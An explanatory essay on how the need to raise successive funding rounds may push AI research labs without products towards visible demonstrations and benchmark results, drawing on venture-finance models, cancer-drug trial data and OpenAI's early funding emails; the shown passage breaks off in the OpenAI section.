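# How fundraising cycles put pressure on AI research labs that have no product

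## How an AI lab without revenue pays for its research

A pre-product AI lab is a company that does AI research but has no product on sale, or no meaningful revenue from one. It pays its researchers and rents its computers with money from investors, who buy shares hoping the research will be worth far more than it cost. Since 2024, researchers leaving OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have founded dozens of these companies. Two of the best known are Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded, and Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati leads. The press and investors call the newer ones neolabs. Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis* credits the word to the reporter Steph Palazzolo, who used it to mean labs pursuing approaches that OpenAI and Anthropic had overlooked.

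An AI lab with no customers escapes the pressure that sales put on research, but when its investors' money runs out, it has to persuade someone to put in more. There are two views on whether this need to raise money creates similar pressure. One is that it doesn't, because investors in these labs know they are paying for years of research and provide very large sums early so that the researchers can work undisturbed. The other is that it does, because costs grow so fast that even a huge sum lasts a short time, and the lab must have something impressive to show before the money is gone.

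### How many such labs there are

The Economist counted 29 neolabs that opened over two years and together raised $23 billion. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites this count and adds that fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, while just over half had published code.

*当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), 新浪科技's Chinese translation of a report by the San Francisco venture firm Leonis Capital, covers 119 AI labs that have together raised $94.3 billion since 2024. Only 16 of them disclose revenue. Nvidia, whose chips most AI labs train on, owns shares in 34 of the labs, more than any venture firm does.

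In *The Virgin Unicorns*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a narrower definition, counting only labs valued above $1 billion with nothing on general sale. He found twelve, which had raised about $30 billion at a combined valuation of about $127 billion. More than half of the money had gone to one company, Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus.

The first two counts seem to differ mainly in which companies they include, since the average lab in each has raised about $0.79 billion. Leonis includes companies that sell things, such as the French model developer Mistral, which has recurring revenue of about $400 million a year. It also includes companies working on humanoid robots, drug discovery and military autonomy, and it covers China as well as the West. The Economist's total of $23 billion is less than the sum of the $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised and the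 $16.2 billion that Etzioni lists for Project Prometheus, so it must leave out at least one large company or use a lower figure for it.

Other counts use different rules. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40 labs and $40 billion raised over three years. Ámbito's *Neolabs* repeats another source's list of ten labs with $11.6 billion in funding, which includes only each lab's latest large round. Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026), in *The Neolab Wild West*, list 86 labs worth a total of $1.68 trillion, but they include OpenAI and Anthropic, and their total adds up valuations rather than money raised.

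Several of the people who made these counts have a financial interest in AI startups. Joshi and his co-authors work for the venture firm NEA, which owns stakes in neolabs, and Radical Ventures invests in them too. Leonis raised a $25 million fund in 2025 from backers who include researchers and executives at Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Raises New Fund to Back AI Startups* (2025). These interests are more of a reason for caution about their advice on which labs to buy than about their tallies of announced rounds.

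In the Leonis data, 60 of the 119 labs, with 60 per cent of the capital, do research that is both expensive to test and slow to turn into sales. These are superintelligence labs without products and labs working on general-purpose robots or drug and materials discovery. Only 8 per cent of the capital is in labs with cheap experiments and quick sales, the pattern that venture funds are used to. Most of the money has therefore gone to the labs most likely to need more before they earn any.

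### From pitch to closing

A funding round is a sale of new shares to investors at an agreed price. It begins with a pitch, to which an ordinary start-up brings slides with customers and growth figures. Ben Spector, a doctoral student at Stanford, pitched investors in autumn 2025 with no traditional slide deck, no idea for a hit product and no near-term plan to make money. His lab, Flapping Airplanes, still raised $180 million, as the Wall Street Journal reported in an article that Mint republished in January 2026.

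Investors who like the pitch investigate the company. One of them, the lead, offers a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding document that sets out the price and the investors' main rights. Others join on the same terms. Etzioni finds ten to twenty investors in each of his labs' rounds, including banks and sovereign wealth funds, because venture firms alone could not fill rounds of this size. At the closing, everyone signs and the company receives the money.

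Investors buy shares at a price based on a valuation of the whole company. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion at a post-money valuation of $12 billion, which includes the new cash. The company was therefore worth $10 billion pre-money, and the new investors received a sixth of the company. Existing shareholders' percentage stakes shrank by a sixth, which is called dilution. At a pre-money valuation of $5 billion, raising the same $2 billion would have shrunk their stakes by two-sevenths, or nearly 29 per cent. The ratio of a round's valuation to the previous round's, called the step-up, therefore determines how much of the company the founders and staff give up for each further year of research.

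Investors also consider future dilution. Leonis gives the example of a superintelligence lab valued at $32 billion that needs another $15 billion before it can sell anything. If the lab ends up worth $100 billion, today's investor would get back 3.1 times their money without further funding rounds, but only about 2.5 times after dilution. A lab valued at $1 billion that needs only $300 million more would return about 87 times. A lab is worth more now if it can show that it will need less money or make a far larger outcome look likely.

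Besides shares, investors usually get a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, regular information, and a liquidation preference, which returns their money first if the company is sold. Well-known founders can persuade investors to give up some of these rights. According to Future Nexus, a secondary source, the terms at Thinking Machines gave Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined. Investors in that position cannot replace the management, and their main remaining way to exert pressure is to refuse to invest in the next round.

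Investors can also pay a promised sum in tranches, with later payments often depending on whether the company meets a condition. Etzioni writes that biotechnology investors do this and tie each tranche to a scientific result. The labs on his list got their money in one large round on the strength of their founders' records, a mismatch he thinks will end in disappointment. A single payment appeals to researchers because investors can't withhold the rest if an experiment fails. Paying everything at once supports the first of the two rival answers, as long as the money lasts. After that, the lab has to persuade new investors, who will judge all its work at once and may refuse.

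Strategic investors also gain from a lab as its supplier, customer or partner, and Nvidia is the most common example. Radical Ventures finds that Nvidia has joined more neolab funding rounds than any institutional investor. Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026 came with priority access to Nvidia's next generation of chips, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. Some strategic investors contribute computing time directly, as Alphabet is doing for the first year of Discovery Loop, the lab that Jeff Dean left Google to start. A chipmaker has more reason than a pension fund to keep a lab alive, because part of its investment comes back as orders for chips.

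Labs sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity over a period. These contracts secure scarce chips and can impress the next investor. They also require the lab to keep paying however the research goes, even though it could otherwise have cut that spending.

A bad funding round affects staff first, because researchers at these labs take much of their pay in shares or options. Suppose a researcher holds 0.1 per cent of a lab valued at $12 billion, which is worth $12 million on paper. If the next investors will pay only $6 billion pre-money (a "down round"), the holding falls to $6 million, and any option with an exercise price above the new share price has no immediate value. Earlier investors may have a clause that grants them extra shares when the price drops, which dilutes the staff further. If the lab is later sold for less than the investors put in, their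 right to be paid first can use up the whole sale price. A failed round is less visible because the official valuation doesn't change, but employees and recruits can guess that nobody was willing to pay it.

Leonis argues that a lab needs a high valuation to hire, because its equity offer to a senior researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind has to compete with retention packages of eight or nine figures. Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* reports that some investors see a first round of $100 million or $200 million as a way to lock in a small team before OpenAI, Google or Meta can bid for it. Departures make it harder to raise money. After three co-founders left Thinking Machines within a few months, investors began to question founders more closely about their motives, Mint reports.

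Large technology companies will often hire a failing lab's team and pay its investors something. Radical Ventures describes investors who count on this as protection against loss. The prospect makes a failed funding round less frightening for them, and probably for the founders too, but it does little to protect a research programme that the new employer does not want.

### How long the money lasts

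Burn is the cash a lab spends per month or year, and runway is the time until its cash is gone. With constant burn the calculation is a division: $2 billion at $400 million a year lasts five years. If burn starts at b and grows continuously at rate g, the lab has spent (b/g)(e^(gT) − 1) after T years. Setting that equal to its cash C and solving for T gives the runway:

T = ln(1 + gC/b) / g

If burn triples every year, g is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. With C/b equal to 5, the runway is about 1.7 years.

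Raising money also takes time, and a lab that waits until its account is nearly empty will negotiate from a weak position. The table is based on the assumptions that raising money takes six months from first pitch to closing and that the lab initially spends $400 million a year in every case.

| Burn | Runway on $2bn | Latest start of the raise | Cash left at that moment | Runway on $4bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
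| Flat | 5.0 years | 4.5 years | $0.2bn | 10.0 years |
| Doubles each year | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | $0.75bn | 3.0 years |
| Triples each year | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | $1.0bn | 2.3 years |

The lab whose spending is tripling has to start pitching to investors after about 14 months, with half its money still in the bank. Anything it wants to show them has to be ready by then, and it spends some of those months hiring people and waiting for machines. Raising twice as much would give it less than seven more months.

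Joshi and colleagues write that investors in neolabs must be comfortable waiting five to seven years for a commercial signal. Five years would take $2 billion if burn stayed flat, but about $88 billion if it tripled every year. Patient investors can therefore give a lab real freedom if it spends steadily, but much less if it scales up. Much of the disagreement between the two answers depends on g, the rate at which burn grows.

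Private labs seldom publish their burn rate, so the tripling is an assumption, but it is plausible for a lab that plans to train large models. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) put the cost of training one frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and projected that it would soon approach $1 billion. Training datasets double roughly every six months, according to Joshi and colleagues. For a model of fixed size, training computation rises in proportion to the data, so this trend alone would quadruple computation each year, though cheaper chips would offset some of the added cost.

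FutureSearch reports that Reflection AI, a neolab that builds models anyone can download, grew from roughly 60 employees to about 230 in under a year. It rents computing capacity for $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, which is more than four times the starting burn in the example. Either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, so Reflection could cut back.

A lab can also choose to stay small. FutureSearch estimates that Safe Superintelligence has around 50 people, though its computing costs may not be small, since the companies say the Nvidia deal raises its computing capacity by an order of magnitude. No lab can triple its spending every year for long. Starting from $400 million, annual burn would pass $30 billion after four years.

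FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has tried to estimate how far six of these labs are from their goal by forecasting when each will first have a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one in the top five on a recognised index or, for a lab that releases nothing, one that reporting and independent experts credibly place in that class. It also forecast the total capital each lab will have raised by the end of 2028. The last column of the table counts from August 2026, when FutureSearch published its comparison.

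| Lab | Raised so far | Median forecast, total raised by end of 2028 | Median date of first frontier model | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | about $8bn | $12.5bn | April 2031 | 4.7 |
| Reflection AI | about $4.6bn | $7.6bn | October 2031 | 5.2 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | over $2bn | $8.8bn | January 2032 | 5.4 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn | $4.5bn | October 2036 | 10.2 |
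| Discovery Loop | first round not closed | $6.5bn | January 2038 | 11.4 |
| AMI Labs | about $1bn | $2.6bn | June 2039 | 12.8 |

By these medians, every lab raises at least about $1.5 billion more within two and a half years and still has more than two years to go. Thinking Machines would have to raise more than three times what it has already raised. Some figures in the "raised so far" column are also uncertain. FutureSearch regards only $2.13 billion of Reflection's total as firmly confirmed.

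The ranges around the medians are very wide. For Safe Superintelligence, the forecast date runs from November 2027 to July 2039. At the low end of the capital forecasts, four of the six labs raise no more capital. FutureSearch says this could happen through an early acquisition or payment in computing credits, which it does not count as capital.

A frontier model is also a poor proxy for revenue. FutureSearch acknowledges that Thinking Machines might build a good business without one. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded to build systems that model the physical world, could achieve its aim without appearing on an index of text models. The dates are best read as a rough guide to how long the research may take, which for most of these labs spans several funding rounds.

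### What a lab can show instead of revenue

In a first round, investors base the valuation mostly on the founders' records. Etzioni says, "Investors are pricing CVs, not products." By the second round the valuation already reflects those records, so the lab needs another reason for a higher one. A software company could cite revenue and customer retention, and a biotechnology company could cite clinical trials, which have endpoints and a regulator at each stage. Leonis finds nothing comparable for neolabs, whose technical milestones differ from one lab to the next and mostly stay private. Investors instead rely on measures such as the number of well-known researchers, the computing capacity under contract, and how fast the valuation has been rising. Leonis notes that the last measure is circular, because earlier enthusiasm becomes part of the case for the next increase.

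There are four kinds of evidence about the research itself, and the lab has some control over how good each one looks. Economists use the term "window dressing" for the temptation to shift effort towards making the evidence look good, even when this reduces the project's real value.

Demonstrations are the easiest evidence of progress to understand. A robot folds laundry on video, or a model completes a task in front of a visitor. Few viewers can tell how many attempts failed or how close the task was to the training examples, and the lab picks both the task and the take. A release that lets outsiders try their own tasks is much harder to stage. The pressure to have something to show affects even labs that want only to do research. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, tells Globes that such labs in Israel still try to build something they can present to companies.

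Benchmark scores, which are results on a standard set of problems, look more objective. Anybody with access to a model can rerun the test, so a score for a public model is fairly reliable. Only the lab and the people it gives access to can check a score for an unreleased model. The lab can also report only the tests on which it does well, allow its model more attempts or computing time than rivals had, or train on problems that resemble the test. An outside ranking leaves less room for this and can produce a result that few founders would choose to show investors. FutureSearch reports that when Thinking Machines released its model Inkling, it ranked thirteenth among roughly a hundred models in the index of the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. For labs with unusual designs, a suitable benchmark may not exist.

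A research milestone is a result, such as a training method that needs less data, published as a paper or code. Other researchers can check it if the lab releases enough detail, and their judgement influences investors. But most of them cannot repeat a large training run, and the lab decides both what counts as a milestone and which results to publish. Results are easier to check in some fields. Joshi and colleagues point to questions that a measurement can settle, such as whether a molecule binds to its target or whether a new material has the predicted electronic properties. A lab in chemistry or materials can therefore promise milestones much like those of biotechnology more easily than a lab pursuing general intelligence can.

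Private disclosures are results that the lab shows to possible investors but not the public, such as internal evaluations, an unreleased model, or a graph of how performance rises with computing power. Leonis describes companies showing internal evaluations to investors selectively. This evidence is the easiest to select because no rival or independent researcher sees it and can object. Investors can bring in experts, and a chipmaker has its own engineers who know what a training run should look like. A founder who misleads investors also risks a lawsuit and damage to their reputation in a small field. But the experts examine what the lab gives them in the time it allows, and they may get little material and little time when several other firms are competing to join the round.

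## Why funding in stages can reward visible results

Investors who can't check everything a lab shows them can also limit their losses by putting in part of the money now and deciding at each later round whether to add more. This can help or harm the research, depending on what they can see when they decide.

### The option to stop

A hypothetical project needs $1 billion now and $4 billion in two years. It has a one-in-five chance of producing something worth $15 billion, and otherwise it produces nothing. An investor who commits all $5 billion at the start expects to get $3 billion back, a loss of $2 billion on average. But if the first $1 billion pays for an experiment that reveals whether the idea works, the investor can spend the other $4 billion only if it does. The expected profit is then 0.2 × (15 − 4) − 1, or $1.2 billion, which makes the project worth funding in stages.

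Drug companies face the same rising costs. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) cites average costs, in 2000 dollars, of $15.2 million for a Phase I trial, which mainly tests whether a drug is safe; $23.5 million for Phase II, which also tests whether it works; and $86.3 million for Phase III, which has up to several thousand patients. Dropping a bad drug after Phase I therefore saves about $110 million. Roth, who studies staged financing, describes it as one of the practices that venture investors developed to cope with frequent failure and rare, extreme successes.

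The arithmetic for the invented project assumes that the first stage shows whether the project is good. If a share m of bad projects look good anyway, the investor wastes $4 billion on each, and the expected profit falls to 1.2 − 3.2m billion dollars. Once m passes 37.5 per cent, the expected profit is negative, and the investor should not have paid for the first stage either.

### Window dressing

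Cornelli and Yosha's *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (2003) models why a bad project might look good. A venture investor pays in stages and keeps the right to abandon the project. The entrepreneur wants to continue, so she pushes up short-term performance to make abandonment less likely. In an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), she always does this when the investor holds a plain mixture of debt and equity.

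One proposed remedy for faked interim results is convertible debt, a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. A strong interim result makes the exchange attractive, and the exchange leaves the entrepreneur with a smaller part of the company. With the right terms, the prospect of a smaller stake removes her incentive to fake the result.

This remedy is a poor fit for an AI lab's next round. If window dressing gives investors a better impression of the lab, they are more likely to fund it, and they pay a higher share price, so the founders give up less of the company.

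Laux (2026), in *Financing Constraints, Performance Manipulation, and Founder Replacement*, has a different objection to convertible debt. Dilution after a good result also punishes the founder who earned it honestly, so she works less hard. In his model it is better to pay founders something when investors stop the project. A project is good with probability a, and a bad one passes its interim test with probability

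m = (1 − a)(B − Y) / c

B is what the founder personally gains from carrying on, Y is her payment if investors stop, and c measures how costly it is to dress up the results. If Y equals B, she loses nothing when investors stop, so she has no reason to dress up the results. But a founder who needs a lot of outside capital can't set a large Y and still leave investors enough to break even. She has to accept a smaller payment, which gives her a reason to dress up the results.

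Laux then shows that a larger follow-on investment makes the problem worse. It lowers the payment for stopping, increases manipulation and lets more bad projects through, even though more money depends on the decision. He names AI and biotechnology as fields where non-specialist investors struggle to evaluate performance, which makes manipulation easier. Both conditions apply to an AI lab whose second round will run to billions of dollars. These are predictions from a model, though, and Laux proposes ways to test them but doesn't test them himself.

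His formula also suggests that some AI founders will manipulate less. If a founder can expect a well-paid job at a large technology company should the lab fail, that job serves as a Y that the lab's investors don't have to fund. But she may still have a large B, since few employers would let her spend a billion dollars on a research programme she chose herself.

Even a lab that fakes nothing can neglect good research for work whose results are easier to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, studies workers who divide their effort between tasks, some easier to measure than others. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for example, they may teach test technique at the expense of curiosity. An employer may therefore do better to pay a flat wage. A lab facing a funding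 decision has much stronger incentives than a flat wage provides, since it may get billions or nothing. The argument applies only when the tasks compete for effort. If the experiment that teaches researchers the most also makes the best demonstration, rewarding the demonstration does no harm.

Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, similarly argues that plentiful money and an expectation of quick returns encourage AI researchers to exaggerate how fast and how original their work is, and to play down doubts about safety and reliability. She gives the example of the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet, a widely used image-recognition benchmark, while seeking impressive claims for its marketing. Baidu already had a large search business, so its case is evidence that companies will game benchmarks, but not that the need to raise more money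 makes them do it.

### How much effort might move

A small model shows what determines the size of the shift. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A lab puts a share e of its effort into visible results, such as demonstrations and benchmark scores, and the remaining 1 − e into research that investors won't see before the next round. Its chance of refinancing is q₀ + ke, where q₀ is the chance with nothing to show and k is how strongly investors respond to visible results. If the lab gets the money, its payoff is V + w(1 − e). V is the value of staying in business and w is the value of the hidden research. If it doesn't get the money, it receives nothing. The lab therefore chooses e to maximise

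(q₀ + ke)(V + w(1 − e))

Moving effort into view raises the first bracket at rate k and lowers the second at rate w. The gain and the loss balance when k(V + w(1 − e)) = w(q₀ + ke), which gives

e* = [k(V + w) − w·q₀] / (2kw)

If the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, the lab chooses 0 or 1, respectively. The table sets V and w to 1. In its last row, investors ignore visible results, so k is zero and the lab has no reason to produce any.

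| Investors | q₀ | k | Share on visible results | Chance of refinancing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant, easily impressed | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 0.98 |
| More willing, less easily impressed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 25% | 70% | 1.23 |
| Indifferent to visible results | 0.7 | 0 | 0% | 70% | 1.40 |

All three labs have the same chance of refinancing, so counting completed rounds would show no difference between them. But the first lab spends most of its effort on visible results, and its expected payoff is 30 per cent lower than the third's. A lab with more faith in its hidden research shifts less of its effort to visible results. If w is 2 in the first row, the visible share falls from 60 to 35 per cent.

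The starting chance q₀ can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the lab. Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf's *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017) studies the risk that later investors will stay away from a sound project. Each investor needs others to join in the next round, so if they all expect money to be scarce, they all hold back. In the model, cutting q₀ from 0.4 to 0.2 in the first row raises the visible share to 80 per cent, even though the research is unchanged. Investors can protect a lab by giving it more money at the start, but Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that they then lose much of the value of being able to stop funding it. A very large first round involves this trade-off, and it protects the lab only until the money runs out.

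The model exaggerates the harm by giving visible work no lasting value. If visible work were worth half as much as hidden research in the long run, the first lab would put all its effort into visible results, but its expected payoff would be 1.35, close to that of the lab whose investors ignore display. A large shift towards visible work can therefore be fairly harmless if the work is useful in itself.

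Investors might also reward safety results. Suppose the lab puts a share s of its effort into visible safety work, which raises its chance of refinancing by hs. If that work brings no other benefit, the lab produces whichever kind of visible result impresses investors more. The reward therefore has no effect while h is below k, and all the visible effort switches to safety once h exceeds k. A real lab would probably shift its effort more gradually, because the tenth safety evaluation impresses investors less than the first. Either way, the reward doesn't help slow safety research that has nothing to show by the next round.

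A minimum requirement has a different effect. If investors refuse to fund any lab that devotes less than 10 per cent of its effort to safety, the first lab complies by reducing visible capability work from 60 to 55 per cent and hidden research by another five points.

### What staging can prevent

A lab that never had to raise money again could spend years on an idea that doesn't work. When investors stop funding that idea, they free the lab's researchers and computers for something better. Nintil, a blog that covers research funding, discusses a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by backing many projects and dropping those that show little early promise. Nintil objects that the model ignores how these cuts affect which projects researchers propose. Researchers who expect an early cut won't propose slow projects, so the funder never gets to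 judge them.

There is some evidence that investors stop more projects when testing is cheap. Amazon's launch of rented computing in 2006 made internet companies much cheaper to start. Venture investors then terminated more start-ups, according to a 2018 study by Ewens and colleagues that Laux cites. Ewens and colleagues think cheap experiments made it profitable to fund riskier companies, which fail more often. Laux suggests lower costs also allowed better termination payments, which gave founders less reason to disguise failure. By contrast, AI labs whose research is expensive to test hold 90 per cent of the disclosed capital in the Leonis data that 新浪科技 published.

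Investors can also check research that a lab's visible results don't show. In the illustrative model, suppose that careful checking lets them recognise some of this hidden work, so that it adds 0.2(1 − e) to the first lab's chance of refinancing. The best visible share then drops from 60 per cent to zero. To remove the distortion entirely, hidden work needs to earn only two-fifths as much credit as visible work. This is a strong argument for due diligence, and it gives private disclosures a better purpose than impressing investors, provided that investors choose what to examine.

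General scepticism among investors isn't enough to stop founders from manipulating. In Laux's model, investors correctly guess how much founders manipulate and adjust their terms, but founders still manipulate because holding back would only raise their own risk of being stopped. Checks help when they make manipulation harder. With the termination payment held fixed, doubling c, the difficulty of manipulation in Laux's formula, halves the chance that a bad project passes.

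In Yung's (2018) model, funding in stages can produce either more or less manipulation than paying everything at once. He also finds that manipulation persists, because behaviour in early rounds affects later ones. By that logic, a lab that raised its first money on an inflated claim would enter its second round in a different position from one that hadn't.

Contracts can protect exploration too. Gustavo Manso's *Motivating Innovation* (2011) compares a researcher who repeats a known method with one who tries something new. The new approach usually looks worse at first, so an early performance test favours the known one. The best contract for exploration tolerates early failure and pays well for long-term success. The funder may have to promise to continue after a bad start, even if stopping would then look sensible. The researcher also needs prompt feedback, or she will spend too long on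 a dead end.

A neolab with a huge first round has something close to that promise until the money runs out. The next investors may then judge it on the early results that Manso's contract would not penalize.

### Young drug companies

Guedj and Scharfstein studied how companies behave when they have one project and don't want to give it up. They followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. They called a company early-stage if its annual revenue was no more than $30 million in 2000 dollars, which usually meant no drug on the market and only one or two in development. They then divided these companies into those with more than $30 million in cash and those with less.

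| Companies | Drugs in Phase I | Reached Phase II within two years | Of those, reached Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
| Early-stage, less cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

Early-stage companies as a whole advanced 61.4 per cent of their drugs to Phase II, and the drugs then did worse than those of mature companies. Tumours shrank in about 6 per cent of patients in the early-stage companies' trials, against 12 per cent in the mature companies' trials. This difference is not statistically significant in the simplest regression, so the numbers advancing to each phase are firmer evidence. Regulators eventually approved 8.5 per cent of the early-stage companies' drugs that entered Phase II within two years, compared with 28.6 per cent of the mature companies' drugs that did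 so.

Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that managers with a single project are reluctant to abandon it, because they would lose their position and much of the value of their specialised knowledge. The difference in reaching Phase II remained after they adjusted for the novelty of each drug and the size of its market, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because small companies pursue riskier drugs with larger potential rewards. The drugs that early-stage companies brought to market also sold less, with average first-year sales of $12.7 million against $99.7 million, although only seven of their drugs got that far.

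This supports one part of the window-dressing theory, that founders want to continue for reasons their investors don't share. It doesn't show that needing new money causes the problem. If it were the cause, the companies short of cash should have behaved worst, but most of the effect comes from those with plenty. Guedj and Scharfstein's explanation is that a company without cash has to persuade outsiders to pay for Phase II, and outsiders refuse to fund the weakest drugs. If they are right, having to refinance led these companies to make better choices. A lab with $2 billion in the bank and one research idea looks more like the cash-rich group.

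The comparison has a large gap because the study left out private companies. Guedj and Scharfstein thought venture investors might either refuse to pay for weak drugs or encourage a company to start a later trial because that would help it sell shares to the public.

Other studies complicate the explanation. In 2003, Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira found the same pattern, with small firms slightly more likely than large ones to move from Phase I to Phase II and less likely to go on to Phase III, but they attributed it to large firms' experience in running trials. Companies also choose which drugs to test, so their success rate depends partly on how selective they are. *A Breath of Fresh Air* (2009) models that choice across more than 3,000 projects from 1980 to 1994. It also reviews earlier studies, which disagree even on whether drugs licensed from other companies do better or worse than those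 a company develops itself.

### Long grants and short ones

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested Manso's theory on biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, supports scientists for five years at a time and usually renews them at least once. Its first review is lenient, and a scientist who fails a review still gets two years of declining support. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder in the United States, gives grants for specific projects and is less forgiving at renewal.

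Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes scientists with 393 winners of early-career prizes who relied on public grants. They weighted the second group to resemble the first and measured how each group's output changed. By their preferred estimate, Hughes support raised the number of papers by 39 per cent and the number in the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. The Hughes scientists also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment, as one would expect if they were taking larger risks.

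The 96 per cent estimate is reliable only if the statistical adjustment made two unlike groups comparable. Nintil points out that the Hughes scientists already had 2.28 times as many top papers as the comparison group before their appointment. The ratio over their careers was 2.65, a much smaller increase than 96 per cent, though career totals include the earlier papers and would hide part of any real effect. Hughes scientists also gained money and prestige, either of which could have improved their work.

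Azoulay and colleagues describe the typical public grant as lasting three years, but Nintil finds that fewer than a tenth were that short. If most lasted about five years, the two systems differed more in how they treated failure than in how often they reviewed scientists. For an AI lab, the next investor's attitude to a failed experiment would then matter at least as much as the time between rounds.

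Scientists can sometimes explore under strict funders too. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi applied for a public grant for three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third. He put nearly all his effort into that project, knowing that failure would end his funding, and it later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. We can't know how many scientists in his position took the advice.

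A 2010 study by Tian and Wang, cited by Azoulay and colleagues, found that start-ups were more innovative when their venture investors were more tolerant of failure. Start-ups resemble AI labs more closely than university biologists do. But the finding is a correlation, and tolerant investors may also be better at choosing inventive companies.

### Clinical trials and AI milestones

Conter and Ion (2025) describe drug development as a regulated sequence in which each trial phase tests safety and efficacy before the next begins. A company can't skip a phase or easily redefine success after seeing the data. The companies in Guedj and Scharfstein's study could move a weak drug into Phase II, but they couldn't control whether it shrank tumours. Their excessive optimism usually became clear before the most expensive trial. The sequence also requires safety testing first, whether or not investors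 care about it.

As Leonis notes, AI labs have no outside sequence of this kind. Investors instead use signals that mostly reflect what goes into the research rather than what comes out of it. In Leonis's example, Mistral and the robotics company Skild are both valued at $14 billion, although Skild's reported revenue of $30 million is less than a tenth of Mistral's.

In 新浪科技's translation, Leonis suggests a milestone for labs with expensive research and distant sales. The lab should prove that it has a capability a general-purpose lab couldn't copy within one funding cycle. This milestone is sensible, but no regulator or standard test can settle whether a lab has reached it.

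Leonis's argument is weaker for labs that release their models, because outsiders can test a public model within days, much faster than any clinical trial. The comparison with biotechnology fails mainly for labs that release nothing or have no suitable benchmark.

Biotechnology investors don't always wait for trial results either. Isomorphic Labs, which Google DeepMind spun out in 2021 to design drugs with AI, raised $5 billion at a reported valuation of $50 billion before it had tested any medicine in humans. That valuation was higher than Biogen's or BioNTech's, according to *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a column in the Hindustan Times by David Wainer of the Wall Street Journal. Isomorphic's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that he expected human trials to begin by the end of the year, but the company now says only that it is "gearing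 up" for them. Its investors will eventually get the evidence that clinical stages are supposed to provide, because Isomorphic can't sell a drug without completing the trials, but investors in a lab that pursues general intelligence and releases nothing have no comparable test to wait for.

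## OpenAI before its first Microsoft investment, 2015–2019

Most labs don't disclose what they tell their funders. OpenAI's early years are an exception because Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the lab, sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its non-profit purpose. Both sides published emails from a period when OpenAI had no product to sell and was raising money from donors, cloud companies and finally an investor.

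The emails are a partial record. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, notes that the latest exhibits were chosen to support Musk's claims, and OpenAI chose the emails in its own posts to rebut those claims. OpenAI won the trial in 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to The American Lawyer (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of the early years is right.

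### A billion dollars pledged

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit with an announced funding commitment of $1 billion. Two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk told them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide, according to an email that OpenAI published in March 2024. In the same post, OpenAI said the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was a little under a seventh of the pledge.

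The larger figure, $1 billion, was still in use when Microsoft invested in July 2019. Fortune (2019) wrote then that a group of wealthy backers had "endowed" the non-profit with that amount.

In the first years the founders mainly wanted to impress researchers. Musk wrote in February 2016 that OpenAI should achieve something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that the team could produce a conventionally significant result in that time, but that a field-changing one would be riskier and take longer (OpenAI, 2024, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*). Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, argues in *Empire of AI* that the founders also chose non-profit status and the language of openness partly to recruit, according to a summary on Pedro Doria's wiki. A lab can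 therefore be under pressure to show quick results even when it isn't about to raise money.

OpenAI also bought computing at a discount. Amazon sold it $50 million of cloud services for $10 million, and in 2016 Microsoft replaced that deal with $60 million of services for the same price. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million over three years, but OpenAI was on course to use up the allowance in half that time, according to emails quoted in PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. In return, Microsoft hoped for publicity, and in internal slides it predicted a "halo effect" for its cloud platform, Azure. Altman complained to Musk that Amazon had been difficult about marketing commitments.

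### What the founders thought the research would cost

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that a competitive lab now needed a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he asked to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000. He estimated that this would cost at most $12 million for hardware and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year.

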